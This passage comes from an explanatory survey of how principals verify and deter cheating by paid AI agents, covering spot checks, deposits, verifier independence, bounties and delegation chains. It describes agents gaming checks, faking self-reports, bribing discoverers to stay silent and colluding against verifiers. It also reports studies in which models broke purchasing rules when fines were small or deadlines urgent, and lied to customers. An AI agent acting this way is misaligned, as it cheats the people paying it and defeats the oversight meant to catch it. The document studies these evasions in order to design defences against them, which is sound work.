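| 30% | $2.78 | $71 |

The agent's own estimate is a poor source for p. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a success rate of 77%. A principal that believed such an agent would use p = 0.23 when the true figure was 0.78, and would start paying for human review at $93 instead of $27.

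An average can also hide large differences between tasks. In experiments with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Zhao and colleagues found that error rates varied sharply from step to step, so a single pooled rate fit the data poorly. Suppose 90% of the company's posters are simple ones with a 2% error rate, and the rest are complicated ones with an 82% error rate. The average is still 10%. If a bad poster costs $100, a company relying on the average would choose tests for every poster, at an expected cost of $4.50 each. Sending the complicated posters to human review instead lowers the expected cost to about $2.40 per poster.

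The company may not know in advance which posters are complicated, but a cheap check can help sort them. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) studies a check that gives each result a score. If the scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that 80% of results with a score of 0.8 are correct, the best policy has two thresholds. The principal accepts results above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one, and pays for the expensive check only when the score falls between them.

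If accepting a bad poster costs $100, rejecting a good one costs $20, and an $8 review always gives the right answer, the company should accept posters that score above 0.92, reject those below 0.40 and review the rest. Real scores may not be calibrated, so Kiyani and colleagues also designed a version that learns the thresholds as it goes. It sends a small random share of the apparently clear cases to review, because otherwise it would never discover when a very high or low score was wrong.

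The loss L is often harder to estimate than p, but small errors matter little near a threshold. If a bad poster costs $250, choosing tests instead of review adds only $1.25 to the expected cost. When the error is large, underestimating L can be much more expensive than overestimating it. A company that overestimates L and buys review when tests would do can lose at most the $7.50 difference in price. A company that chooses tests because it believes a bad poster costs $200, when it costs $2,000, loses $62.50 per poster, and that figure grows with L. A company that is very unsure about L should lean towards more checking.

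*Some Simple Economics of AGI* points out that a firm chooses its checking budget according to the harm it has to pay for, so the company's own figure for L may also leave out harm to others.

Even with accurate figures for p and L, the catch rate can be misleading when some errors are more serious than others. Tests that catch 60% of errors are less useful than they seem if they find crooked logos but miss wrong dates. The company should measure how much of the expected loss a check prevents, as well as the share of errors it catches.

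### Checks that miss the same errors

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, calculates how much protection extra checks lose when their mistakes overlap. In the paper's example, half of all answers are wrong, and each check accepts 30% of the wrong ones on average. If the checks err independently, 99.8% of the answers that pass five checks in a row are correct. If the correlation between the checks is 0.3, only 95.3% are correct, which makes the share of wrong answers about 20 times as large.

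This happens because the errors that survive the first check are mostly those that are hard for checks to detect. Some errors may be invisible to every check of a given kind. If one in ten bad posters has a wrong date that was already in the brief, and every check relies on the brief, about 1.1% of accepted posters will be bad however many checks the company adds.

Checking can even increase errors when the verifier fails on the same cases as the agents. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) models nine agents that vote on a yes-or-no question. In 10% of cases, flawed evidence misleads most of them. Without a verifier, the majority is wrong 11.57% of the time. If the verifier fails whenever the evidence is flawed, having it decide every case raises the error rate to 11.80%, and the principal also has to pay for the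 verification.

In the same model, a verifier that resists the flawed evidence is useful, but the principal has to choose the right cases to check. If flawed evidence misleads each agent 90% of the time, a unanimous vote often reflects a shared mistake. When the principal checks 24% of cases, the error rate is 6.73% if it starts with unanimous votes and 9.98% if it checks close votes instead.

Estimates of how much real models' mistakes overlap vary. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard in that study, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the mistakes of three leading AI judges overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. The two studies measure different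 things, and the overlap probably depends on the task.

On questions about medical images, *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, even when the source of each answer was hidden. But a different kind of checker may still share a model's errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper, specialised judges and found that both kinds were wrong in many of the same places, so combining them gained little. The company can measure the overlap between its own two checks by running both on posters it knows are bad and counting how many get past both.

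### Very large losses

When the possible loss is large enough, the best choice may be not to act at all. In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) study agents that act on stored facts, such as a delivery address that may be out of date. They prove that if a check is imperfect but not too burdensome, then as the possible loss grows, the best choice moves from acting without checking, to checking first, to declining without checking. A check is useful only if its result could change what the agent does.

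Suppose cancelling a post costs the company $100 in lost sales. One post in ten is bad, and an $8 check is right 95% of the time for both good and bad posts. The company should publish unchecked if a bad post would cost less than about $232, check first if it would cost between $232 and about $15,600, and cancel if it would cost more. Above $15,600, the check isn't worth buying because even a post that passes has a 0.6% chance of being bad.

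These calculations use averages, which many people reject for rare disasters. Suppose a job has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a $1 million loss. The expected loss is $10, so under the basic rule a $15 check that removes the risk isn't worth buying. Skipping the check may be reasonable for a large firm with many unrelated risks of this size, because its total losses will stay close to the average. But one such loss would bankrupt a small company with $50,000 in the bank, and savings on other jobs couldn't make up for it.

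One alternative is to limit conditional value at risk, which is the average loss in the worst cases. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) gives an example in which the mean loss over 100 runs is 10, but the mean over the worst ten is 100. These runs would meet a limit of 20 on the overall mean but exceed the same limit on the mean of the worst tenth.

The result depends on how much of the tail the company measures. For the $1 million risk, the average loss in the worst tenth of jobs is only $100, if nothing else goes wrong. In the worst thousandth, it is $10,000. *READY or Not* (2026) therefore recommends that firms fix the loss measure, the size of the tail and the acceptable limit before they test an agent. If the test contains too few bad cases for a reliable estimate, they should report insufficient evidence instead of relaxing the limit. The evidence will usually be insufficient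 for very rare events, because the company would need about 300,000 jobs without a disaster to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 100,000.

Insurance can spread a rare loss over many companies, but it works less well if their agents all fail together. A single fault in a model used by thousands of clients could lead to claims from all of them at once. Using a synthetic portfolio, *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) found that better information about risk doesn't fix a premium formula that ignores common shocks and the capital an insurer needs for very bad years.

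A company can combine methods. It can set a minimum verification level for any action that could bankrupt it or seriously harm someone else, and use the expected-cost rule to decide whether to pay for a higher level.

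## Spot checks and deposits for an agent that may cheat

The expected-cost rule doesn't fit an agent that may cheat, because the agent or its owner weighs the gain from cheating against the chance of getting caught. The principal can therefore discourage bad work without checking all of it, if the penalty for getting caught is large enough.

### The deterrence condition

Sharma calculates how expensive cheating has to be. Let P be the price, B the agent's deposit, E the part of the price the agent receives before the verdict, C the agent's cost of honest work, and q the probability that someone detects bad work, proves it and gets a ruling in time.

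An honest agent gets its deposit back and earns P − C. Suppose a cheating agent delivers something worthless that cost it nothing. If it gets away with this, it earns P. If it gets caught, it keeps E but loses the deposit, which leaves it with E − B. On average it earns

(1 − q)·P + q·(E − B) = P − q·((P − E) + B)

Honest work pays at least as well as cheating when

q·((P − E) + B) ≥ C

The left side is what the agent expects to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it saves. Any part of the price that the agent hasn't yet received deters cheating just as the deposit does.

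The principal usually doesn't know C. But an agent that bids sensibly won't charge less than the work costs it, so C is at most P. Putting P in place of C gives a rule that needs no private information:

B ≥ P·(1 − q)/q + E

Every dollar paid early raises the required deposit by a dollar. If the agent gets $100 in advance on a $180 job and q is 0.9, the deposit has to be $120 instead of $20.

### A $180 job

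In Sharma's example, the price is $180, the deposit is $18 and the agent receives nothing before the verdict. Under the general rule, this deposit deters cheating only if q is at least 180/198, or about 0.909, which means catching more than nine in ten cheats. Sharma calls a deposit of 10% conventional.

The last column of this table shows how much smaller the deposit could be if the principal knew that honest work costs the agent $60:

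| q | Deposit if C is unknown | Deposit if C is $60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | $0 | $0 |
| 0.909 | $18 | $0 |
| 0.90 | $20 | $0 |
| 0.50 | $180 | $0 |
| 0.303 | $414 | $18 |
| 0.10 | $1,620 | $420 |

The general rule is very conservative for this agent. If its cost is known to be $60, the original $18 deposit is enough at a q of about 0.30, and when q is above one in three, withholding the price is enough to deter cheating without a deposit. *AME* (2026), which describes a scheme for crediting contributors to generative AI, also reports a roughly inverse relationship between checking and deposits in a simulation.

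The bottom row applies if the principal checks a random tenth of deliveries and catches every bad one it checks. If it misses one in five of the bad deliveries it checks, q falls to 0.08 and the general rule requires $2,070.

A deposit that deters the agent from delivering a blank page may not deter partial cheating. Suppose the agent saves $20 by using a cheaper image model, and the company would prove this only one time in twenty. With $198 at stake, the agent expects to lose $9.90, so it still gains by switching.

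### Drawing the sample

Spot checks work only if the agent can't tell which deliveries the principal will check. The agent also needs protection, since a principal that chooses freely could check only the deliveries it hopes to reject. Sharma therefore requires a draw that combines a number chosen by the principal with the delivery itself. One way to do this is:

1. Before delivery, the company picks a long random number and sends the facilitator its hash.
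2. The agent submits its work, along with a hash of the work.
3. The company reveals the number, and anyone can compare it with the earlier hash.
4. Software hashes the number and the delivery's hash together and converts the result into a fraction between 0 and 1. If the fraction is below 0.1, a verifier checks the delivery.

The agent can't adjust its work to avoid a check because it doesn't know the number, and the company can't adjust the number because it chose the number before seeing the work. The company could still refuse to reveal the number when it dislikes the result, so the contract should penalise refusal.

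*A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) proposes another way to choose which jobs to check in a market where strangers run AI models on their own graphics cards. The draw uses a public random number that is released only after the deadline for recording finished jobs. Anyone can repeat the draw for every recorded job, so the market's operator can't secretly check less often or single out particular workers. A job with no record goes to a dispute procedure, so a worker can't avoid the draw by failing to record a job.

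### When sampling is worth it

Sharma distinguishes three situations by the cost of a check relative to the price:

- Well under 1%: the principal can check every delivery. Deterrence then needs no deposit, so the deposit only has to cover possible harm.
- Around 1%: sampling is efficient, but the deposit needed to keep cheating rare approaches the price.
- Above about 10%: no deposit that an agent would sensibly put up makes it worthwhile for outsiders to look for bad work. The contract may not rely on them for detection.

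The boundaries are rough, and they depend on how expensive it is to tie up money. Suppose locking up a deposit for a week costs the agent 0.1% of it, and the agent adds this to its price. If a perfect check costs k, the total cost per job is

q·k + 0.001·P·(1 − q)/q

which is lowest when q = √(0.001·P/k). For the $180 job, this gives:

| Cost of a check | Share of jobs to check | Deposit | Total cost per job | Cost of checking every job |
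|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 60% | $120 | $0.42 | $0.50 |
| $1.80 | 32% | $389 | $0.96 | $1.80 |
| $18 | 10% | $1,620 | $3.42 | $18 |

Sampling saves only eight cents when a check costs 50 cents, so the company may as well check everything. When a check costs $18, sampling saves more than $14 a job, but only if the agent can put up a $1,620 deposit.

Outsiders are in a worse position than the company because they get paid only when they find something. If 2% of deliveries are bad, an outsider needs 50 checks on average to find one. At $18 each, those checks cost $900, far more than the $198 the agent has at stake under the original contract.

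### Where the idea comes from

*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) models this problem with two people who share a financial risk, where only one can see how much money came in unless they pay for an audit. If the contract has to specify exactly when an audit happens, the best contract requires an audit only when reported income is low. Insurance with a deductible works this way, because the insurer investigates only losses large enough to claim for.

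Townsend then gave an example in which random audits do better. The threat of an audit keeps reports honest, and the two sides save the cost of most audits. Both need to trust the random draw that decides whether to audit, so Townsend imagined an urn whose odds they both know. If the contract can impose a severe enough penalty, the chance of an audit can be as close to zero as they like, but it can't be zero, because then nothing would discourage lying.

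Mookherjee and Png (1989), in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution*, showed that random audits are optimal in very general circumstances. They also found that the principal should reward people whose audited reports turn out to be true. PACT has deposits but no such reward.

Belenkiy, Chase and colleagues (2008), in *Incentivizing Outsourced Computation*, applied the idea to computing jobs done by strangers. Their rule is that the fine must be at least (1 − p)/p times the reward, where p is the chance that a cheat gets caught. This is Sharma's general rule with nothing paid early, and like Sharma's, it doesn't require knowing the contractor's costs. They suggested collecting the fine in advance as a deposit, and warned that large fines would keep contractors out.

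An agent may also cheat by guessing. Suppose it has to decide whether a payment is fraudulent, and 99% of payments are genuine. An agent that always answers "genuine" is wrong only 1% of the time, so even if the principal checks every answer, the probability p of catching it is 0.01 per answer, and the fine has to be 99 times the reward. Belenkiy and colleagues propose requiring a hash of all the intermediate steps, which a guesser can't produce. This works only if the verifier can reproduce those steps exactly, which is difficult for much of the work that AI agents do.

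### When honest agents get convicted

The condition so far assumes that an honest agent never loses its deposit. Let f be the probability that it does, along with whatever part of the price it hasn't yet received. Honest work then earns P − C − f·((P − E) + B) on average, and the condition becomes

(q − f)·((P − E) + B) ≥ C

Only the gap between q and f deters cheating. When an agent labels 2,000 comments with an AI model, a byte-for-byte comparison fails honest and dishonest work almost equally often, so the gap is close to zero and no realistic deposit would deter cheating.

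Suppose the company checks a tenth of deliveries, and the check catches all bad work but also fails 5% of good work. Then q is 0.1 and f is 0.005. The general rule now requires a deposit of about $1,715, and an honest agent loses $9.47 per job on average. If the company checks half of the deliveries, the deposit falls to $199, but the average loss is still $9.47, because an honest agent is wrongly penalized five times as often and loses a fifth as much each time. Only a more accurate check would reduce that average loss.

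Lin and Zhang prove a similar result for their market. If honest workers will accept losing at most 1% of their income, and checks catch 90% of cheating, then the checks must wrongly flag no more than 0.9% of honest jobs. A longer wait for payment or a busier market doesn't change this limit.

Honest errors also count towards f, since a verifier often can't tell a mistake from a deliberate shortcut. If the company catches every error, an honest agent that gets one poster in ten wrong loses its $18 deposit and $180 fee on one job in ten. The contract should therefore let the agent correct its first failure if the work is reversible, although this also makes cheating less risky.

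### Agents without money for a deposit

A new agent may be good at its job but unable to afford the $1,620 deposit. In Lin and Zhang's market, unpaid earnings replace most of the deposit. Workers wait a period, such as seven days, to be paid for each job, and a worker caught cheating loses everything it is owed. The more a worker is owed, the smaller the share of its jobs that needs checking. In their model, about one check every three days is enough whether a worker does 200 jobs a day or 20,000.

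The market doesn't yet owe a new agent anything, so it always checks the agent's first job and asks for a deposit of about a ninth of one payment. An agent that cheats and returns under a new name has to go through this stage again.

This arrangement needs quick verdicts. Suppose an agent is owed $100 for 100 banners, could save up to $1 on each by cheating, and has a 1% chance of getting caught on each. Cheating once carries an expected loss of $1, which is just enough to deter it. But if it cheats on all 100 banners before the first verdict arrives, it can save $100 and has a 63% chance of losing the $100 it is owed, so it can come out $37 ahead on average. A contract should therefore limit how many jobs an agent can have awaiting a verdict.

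A reward for passing a check can deter cheating even on a single job, where waiting for earnings to build up doesn't help. Take the $180 job, which costs an honest agent $60, with a perfect check on one delivery in ten. The company could pay $133.33 per job, plus a bonus of $466.67 whenever a checked delivery passes. An honest agent still receives $180 on average and earns $120 after costs. A cheat gets $133.33 nine times in ten and otherwise nothing, which also averages $120, so it gains nothing by cheating. The agent doesn't need to put down a deposit, but its income is less steady. The company now also saves money by skipping checks, so it is even more important that the agent can verify the draw that decides which deliveries are checked.

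### Repeated dealings

Repeated work can strengthen deterrence, because an agent that cheats also risks losing future business. With C at $60 and q at 0.1, the agent must have $600 at stake to be deterred. The price and the $18 deposit provide $198, and the profit from four more jobs, at $120 each, would cover the remaining $402. This works only if the company would drop the agent for cheating and the agent couldn't return under another name.

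But a deposit that covers many jobs can shrink until it no longer deters cheating. Suppose a provider has a $1,000 deposit and saves $2 a day by running a cheaper model. A verifier checks one day in a hundred and takes 20% of the deposit whenever it finds cheating. The expected penalty is $2 a day, just enough to deter the provider. After one conviction, the deposit is down to $800, and from then on the expected penalty is at most $1.60 a day, less than the provider saves by cheating.

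Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, analyse this problem for networks that check AI providers at random. They calculate that three existing designs pass the single-round test, but a provider that cheats persistently could earn 1.5% to 8% more than an honest one. One of the three is EigenAI, whose own paper, *EigenAI* (2026), states that cheating has a negative expected payoff at any reasonable rate of challenges.

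The disagreement depends partly on how much a convicted provider loses. Shang and colleagues assume that a provider loses only part of its deposit with each conviction, and show that the problem disappears if it loses the whole deposit. For networks that keep partial penalties, they propose more frequent checks and larger penalties for providers with a bad history, along with a delay before providers can withdraw their deposits. In simulations, these measures reduced the profit from cheating by 31% to 54%. In PACT, each contract has its own deposit, so a penalty on one job doesn't reduce the deposit for the next.

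### When the harm is larger than the deposit

The deterrence condition compares the agent's possible loss with its own gain and leaves out the principal's loss. If an agent could sell the customer list for $5,000 and the company could prove the theft only one time in ten, it would take $50,000 at stake to deter the agent, on a job worth a few cents. It is much easier for the company to withhold the customers' names than to require a stake that large.

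A deposit that deters cheating can still be too small to pay for the damage. In Sharma's example, if someone proves the verdict wrong after the agent received its $180, the company can recover only the $18 deposit. Sharma recommends basing deposits on possible harm instead of a percentage of the price. If a bad data file could cost the company $500, it should ask for a $500 deposit even when it checks every delivery. It would also have to raise the contract's limit on what the agent can owe, which is $180 in the example. PACT leaves any loss above that limit to be settled outside the protocol.

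Some agents may want to do damage and not care about profit. Belenkiy and colleagues calculate that a fine just large enough to deter a selfish contractor lets a malicious one return only wrong answers and still break even. If one wrong answer in ten gets caught, raising the fine from 9 to 50 times the reward limits a malicious contractor to wrong answers less than 20% of the time. This limit assumes that the contractor has to pay its fines out of its earnings, so it doesn't hold for a saboteur with outside funding.

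### Whether an AI agent responds to a fine

The agent's owner usually puts up the deposit, while an AI model decides how to do the work. The deposit gives the owner a reason to choose a reliable model and check its output before delivery, but it does not necessarily affect the model's own decisions.

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation required the company to buy from suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. The company would have to pay any fine. When the instructions stated the rule firmly and mentioned no fine, ten of the models complied every time.

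Mentioning a $2,400 fine and saying that an audit was unlikely made seven of the twelve models less compliant. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%, then returned to 100% when the fine was $7,200 and an audit was likely. The other five models complied every time despite the small fine. Each figure comes from at most 25 trials, so small differences mean little, but Gemini's drop is too large to be chance.

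Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of daycare centres in which more parents came late after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because the parents saw the fine as a price. A deposit that is too small could have the same effect on some models. The owner can reduce this risk by leaving the amount out of the model's instructions, since the facilitator can enforce the deposit even if the instructions don't mention it.

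Deadlines had an even stronger effect. With the small fine and a less firmly worded rule, no model complied more than 9% of the time when an employee said the purchase was urgent. Task contracts have deadlines too, so a model may cut corners to meet one even when its owner would lose money.

Two other experiments suggest that models don't respond to penalties as the theory predicts. People cooperate more in one group game when they can punish one another, but *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found no such gain among AI agents at any model size tested. In the simulated market described in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), a merchant's reputation suffers only when complaints exceed a small limit. A perfectly calculating merchant would lie just enough to stay within that limit. An AI model told to do this lied far too often, ruined its reputation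 and did much more harm to customers than the calculating merchant would have.

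## Who checks, who pays, and what happens with subcontractors

A verification level specifies a kind of check, but someone has to run the check and pay for it. How far the principal can rely on the result depends on who does, and it is harder to establish who does when the agent hires other agents.

### How each level divides the work

At level 1 of the scheme by Wang and colleagues, the principal only looks up a record of earlier checks on the agent's work. A company that hires an agent because the agent made 50 good banners for other clients is relying on checks that those clients paid for.

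For a trial task, the principal has to prepare a task with a known answer, and each candidate has to do it. If a trial costs five cents in computing and an agent wins one job in four, the agent has to earn back 20 cents of unpaid trials on every job it wins. Principals can also abuse free trials. A company that needs 2,000 customers sorted into regions could send 20 of them to each of 100 agents as a "trial" and get the whole job done without hiring anyone. A small fee for each trial would remove most of the temptation.

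At level 3, the agent does most of the extra work. It runs the protected hardware, keeps the log and signs the evidence, while the principal's software checks signatures and hashes, which takes little computing. When that software ranks candidates, it can count the resources needed for verification against them, so an agent that takes more resources to check may rank lower.

Wang and colleagues leave open how to pay agents for the computing and energy they use. The payment column in this table shows who is likely to pay at first, though an agent will usually try to recover its share through the price it charges.

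| Method | Principal's effort | Agent's effort | Third party's effort | Who pays at first | Who learns what |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track record | Looks up the record | None, or signs a receipt | Keeps the ledger | Earlier principals | Readers of the ledger learn about past jobs |
| Trial tasks | Prepares and marks the trial | Does the trial | None | Both sides | The agent sees a sample of the work |
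| Execution evidence | Checks signatures, software and logs | Runs secure hardware and produces the evidence | The chip maker vouches for the hardware | Mostly the agent | The principal may learn the agent's methods |
| Independent check of the result | Agrees on the test | Delivers the work | Runs the test and signs a verdict | Whoever funds the verifier | The verifier sees the work and often the input |

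### Independent verifiers

The verification level doesn't determine who runs the check. Suppose a contract for sorting customers by region requires someone to repeat the job and compare the results. The agent could do this itself and report a perfect match, but an agent that made up the regions can also make up the report. The same report from an independent party is much better evidence, even though the method is identical.

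Sharma therefore requires PACT's verifier to be independent of the parties to the contract. Whoever evaluates the verdict must determine independence from the identities in the contract, not from the verifier's own declaration. The facilitator can't be the verifier either. Software must remove trivial differences, such as a trailing slash, before comparing identities, because otherwise an agent could pass as somebody else by adding one character. If the software can't parse an identity, it must not treat that party as independent.

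This rule compares names, so it won't detect when the agent's owner also owns the verifier under another name. An independent verifier may also have little to lose. In Sharma's $180 contract, the verification budget is 50 cents and the verifier puts down no deposit. A failing verdict costs the agent the $180 price and its $18 deposit, so a bribe of a few dollars would leave both the agent and the verifier better off.

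Independence also matters for the underlying evidence. *ADF-EA* (2026), which describes a system for checking whether an agent's actions took effect, requires some evidence to come from a different provider than the one that did the work. For the company's post, that evidence could come from the social network.

The social network's records can also show who was at fault for a failure. In *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, the verifier compares evidence that the agent made a valid, timely request with evidence of how the service responded. The system reruns the agent if the agent was at fault, and waits and checks again if the service was. If the evidence is inconclusive, the system escalates the problem and checks once more. Without this comparison, an agent could lose its deposit because the social network was down.

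### The verification fund

PACT keeps three separate pools of money. In the $180 contract, they are the company's $180, the agent's $18 deposit and a verification fund of 50 cents. The fund pays for checks and repays the costs of anyone who proves the work was bad. In Sharma's diagram of the process, the agent pays into the fund and later gets the money back along with the deposit, less whatever the facilitator has spent.

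The July version of PACT repaid these costs from the agent's forfeited deposit, which was far too small for some checks. If an outsider could prove the work was bad only by repeating the whole job, they might have to spend about $180 to get back at most $18.

Paying the regular verifier from the deposit would cause other problems. The deposit is available only when the work fails, so a verifier would earn nothing for passing good work, and one that needed the money would have a reason to fail it. Any money paid to the verifier would also leave less to compensate the company.

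A separate fund can still be too small. In Sharma's example, fifty cents covers the agreed test but almost none of a full repetition. The regular verifier may also have spent the fund before an outsider proves the work bad. Under Sharma's rules, the facilitator must repay the outsider's costs from the fund before it compensates the company from the deposit. Taken literally, this rule means an empty fund could delay the company's compensation. The parties can reduce this risk by funding at least two checks.

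### Challenges from outsiders

During PACT's challenge window, anyone can submit a signed challenge with proof that the work was bad, such as a list of the agreed tests that it fails. An independent party then evaluates the proof. If it agrees with the challenger, its verdict replaces the earlier pass, and the facilitator keeps both verdicts on record. The facilitator then distributes the money in this order:

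1. The company gets back any part of the price that the agent hasn't yet received.
2. The challenger gets its documented costs from the verification fund.
3. The company gets compensation from the deposit.
4. The challenger gets a reward, called a bounty, from what remains of the deposit.
5. Any remainder goes to a destination outside the contract, unless the contract assigns it to the company.

Sharma advises against assigning the remainder to the company, because a company that could collect more than it lost would have a reason to invent failures.

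If an outsider overturns a pass in the $180 contract, compensating the company uses up the whole $18 deposit. The outsider recovers its costs but gets no bounty, so it has no financial reason to look for bad work.

Developers discussing the proposal by De Rossi and colleagues describe other ways to share the money. In a system called AgentChain, anyone can dispute a result, and the winner of the dispute collects both sides' deposits and the price. This rewards outsiders generously, but if an outsider wins, the buyer doesn't get its money back. AgentBond, another system, instead pays the agent's forfeited deposit to the client.

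False challenges are also a problem, since each one needs an independent evaluation. Sharma lets the facilitator require a deposit from challengers, which goes to the verification fund if the challenge fails. The deposit is optional because it also discourages honest challengers. Tomašev and colleagues would require a principal to match the agent's deposit before disputing the work. If the agent deposited $500 on a $180 job, the company would have to deposit $500 to dispute it.

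The idea of a bounty is older than these schemes. Belenkiy and colleagues considered giving the same computing job to several contractors and checking the answer only if they disagreed. But the contractors could all return the same false answer and never get caught. A bounty gives each contractor a reason to expose the others.

According to Sharma, they calculated that the bounty must be at least

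*r* / (1 − *a*)

where *r* is the normal reward for a job and *a* is how often a cheat would be right anyway. For the cheat that always answers "genuine" and is right 99% of the time, the bounty has to be at least 100 times the reward.

### Paying for silence

Someone who discovers bad work can report it or accept payment from the agent to keep quiet. Suppose the $180 job has a $500 deposit and a $500 liability limit. The agent passes the first check and receives its $180. An outsider then finds proof that the work was bad, and the official bounty for reporting it is $100.

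If the outsider reports this, the agent loses the $500 deposit. The company gets $180 of it, the outsider gets $100, and the other $220 leaves the contract. If the agent instead pays the outsider $300 to keep quiet, both are $200 better off than if the outsider had reported it. Any payment between $100 and $500 benefits both. The company loses its compensation, and the next principal sees a clean record.

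Raising the bounty to $500 would make bribery unprofitable, but it would leave nothing for the company and make false challenges very attractive. Sharma instead pays the full bounty to everyone who independently discovers the same bad work. If five people discover it, the agent would have to pay at least $500 in bribes, so it would gain nothing.

But the deposit can't fund that many bounties. Compensating the company leaves only $320, enough for three. The agent could pay three people $110 each to stay silent and still save $170, if it could find them all and trust them not to report it anyway. PACT's contract format also has no field for the size of the bounty, so outsiders can't tell from the contract how much they would earn.

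Sharma's other measure is to let the company itself challenge the work. The company won't accept a bribe smaller than the $180 compensation it would give up. But the agent could still offer $300, which would more than compensate the company but keep the failure off the agent's record. Sharma acknowledges that the two measures only reduce the problem, and that a determined agent can still pay a single discoverer to stay silent.

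### Outside checks on confidential work

An outsider usually needs both the input and the result to prove that the work is bad. For a customer-sorting job, that could mean showing strangers the names and addresses the company wanted to protect. Sharma doesn't resolve this conflict, but forbids contracts from relying on outsiders to detect bad work if they can't see the content.

The company can name a verifier that promises confidentiality, although this gives one more party access to the list. Sharma recommends that contracts state how long the parties keep data and warns that keeping it for disputes can conflict with a person's right to have it erased.

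A developer in the discussion started by De Rossi and colleagues proposes proofs about computations on encrypted data, so that the verifier never sees the contents. For this job, the company could more simply send only postcodes and row numbers, which would let outsiders check the sorting with much less risk to its customers.

### When an agent hires another agent

Suppose the company pays a campaign agent $180 to produce and publish a poster, and the campaign agent hires a drawing agent for $60. Tomašev and colleagues describe this as a chain from A to B to C. The company (A) has a contract with the campaign agent (B) but not with the drawing agent (C). It may not know who the drawing agent is, because the campaign agent may want to keep its supplier secret.

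In Tomašev and colleagues' scheme, each agent checks the work of the agent it hired and passes a signed report up the chain. The campaign agent's report might record that the drawing is finished, scored 0.87 for quality and used five hours of GPU time. The campaign agent delivers the finished work with all the signed reports from further down the chain. The company then checks the campaign agent's own work and whether that agent properly checked the drawing.

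The signature proves who wrote the report, but it doesn't prove that the check took place. The campaign agent gets paid sooner if the drawing passes, so it isn't independent. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party certify the agent's monitoring. The company receives the poster anyway, so it can also check the drawing itself.

Instructions can also change as a task passes from one agent to the next. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) describes a protocol in which the user lists the agents allowed to work on a task and sets a deadline. Each agent signs a message containing its result, the remaining work, and a hash of the previous message. The protocol's checks are meant to stop an agent in the middle of the chain from secretly changing the deadline or adding an agent to the list. Under one setting, an agent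 verifies only the signature of the agent directly before it, so it depends more on that agent's honesty.

### Who owes the company money

If the drawing agent fails, the campaign agent still owes the company the full remedy in their contract. Under Sharma's rules, the drawing agent's deposit compensates the campaign agent, and the company doesn't have to wait for that payment.

Otherwise, the campaign agent could hire a second agent that it secretly controlled, give it a $6 deposit and let it fail. It could then offer the company the $6 and keep the rest. Sharma advises agents that subcontract to make sure their subcontracts' liability limits add up to at least what they could owe. In Sharma's own example, the two subcontracts have limits of $60 each and the main contract has a limit of $180, so the agent in the middle may have to cover $60 or more itself.

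A facilitator must also confirm that the buyer in the subcontract is the seller in the main contract. In the July version, an attacker could hire itself for a trivial task, name a competitor's contract as the parent and fail on purpose. The competitor would then lose its deposit.

Long delegation chains make it hard for the person at the top to know who is responsible. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything below it in the chain or stop and ask the person for new authority.

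### Why the subcontract has to close first

In PACT, a contract's final record includes a hash that commits to the final records of its subcontracts, so the subcontracts have to close first. The July version ordered only the deadlines for the work. A dispute over a subcontract could therefore continue after the main contract was due to close, leaving the main contract without a subcontract record it needed.

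Sharma now requires that

subcontract deadline + its challenge window + its maximum dispute time < main deadline + main challenge window

Sharma's example allows one hour for challenges and 24 hours for disputes. If the company's deadline is 5 p.m. on Friday and the subcontract has the same time limits, the drawing agent's deadline must be before 5 p.m. on Thursday. If the drawing agent hires an illustrator on the same terms, the illustrator's deadline must be before 5 p.m. on Wednesday. Each further layer takes another day from the schedule.

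The facilitator also keeps the campaign agent's deposit until every contract below it has closed. This keeps the money available if something goes wrong, but makes subcontracting more expensive for an agent with little cash.

### The weakest agent in the chain

In *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, Baxi (2026) proposes a rule about which agents may join a chain. Baxi gives each agent a tier, which rates the agent itself, unlike the verification levels in a task contract. Each agent is tested on whether it obeys constraints, rejects invented facts and responds well to ethical challenges. Its tier is the lowest it reaches on any of the three tests.

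A chain's tier is that of its lowest-rated agent. If the campaign agent has tier 4 and the drawing agent has tier 2, together they can't do a task that requires tier 3. The agent that delegates the work remains liable for any violations, and its audit record includes the delegation. Baxi proves that agents can't get a higher tier by combining their different strengths, which follows directly from taking the minimum.

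Rating a chain by its lowest-rated agent stops a highly rated agent from passing its privileges to an unqualified one. But this rule ignores the length of the chain, so ten tier 3 agents in a row get the same rating as one, even though each can add errors.

### How errors build up along a chain

The model by Anand and Singh also covers this build-up. As before, *g* is the probability that an agent introduces a new error, and ρ is the share of inherited errors that its check catches. If a fraction *m* of the inputs are bad, the fraction of bad outputs is

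*g* + (1 − *g*)(1 − ρ)*m*

The first term covers new errors. The second covers cases in which the agent makes no new error but misses one it inherited. In a long chain, the fraction of bad outputs settles at

*g* / (*g* + ρ − *g*ρ)

The table applies this to agents that each introduce errors 5% of the time, starting from a correct brief.

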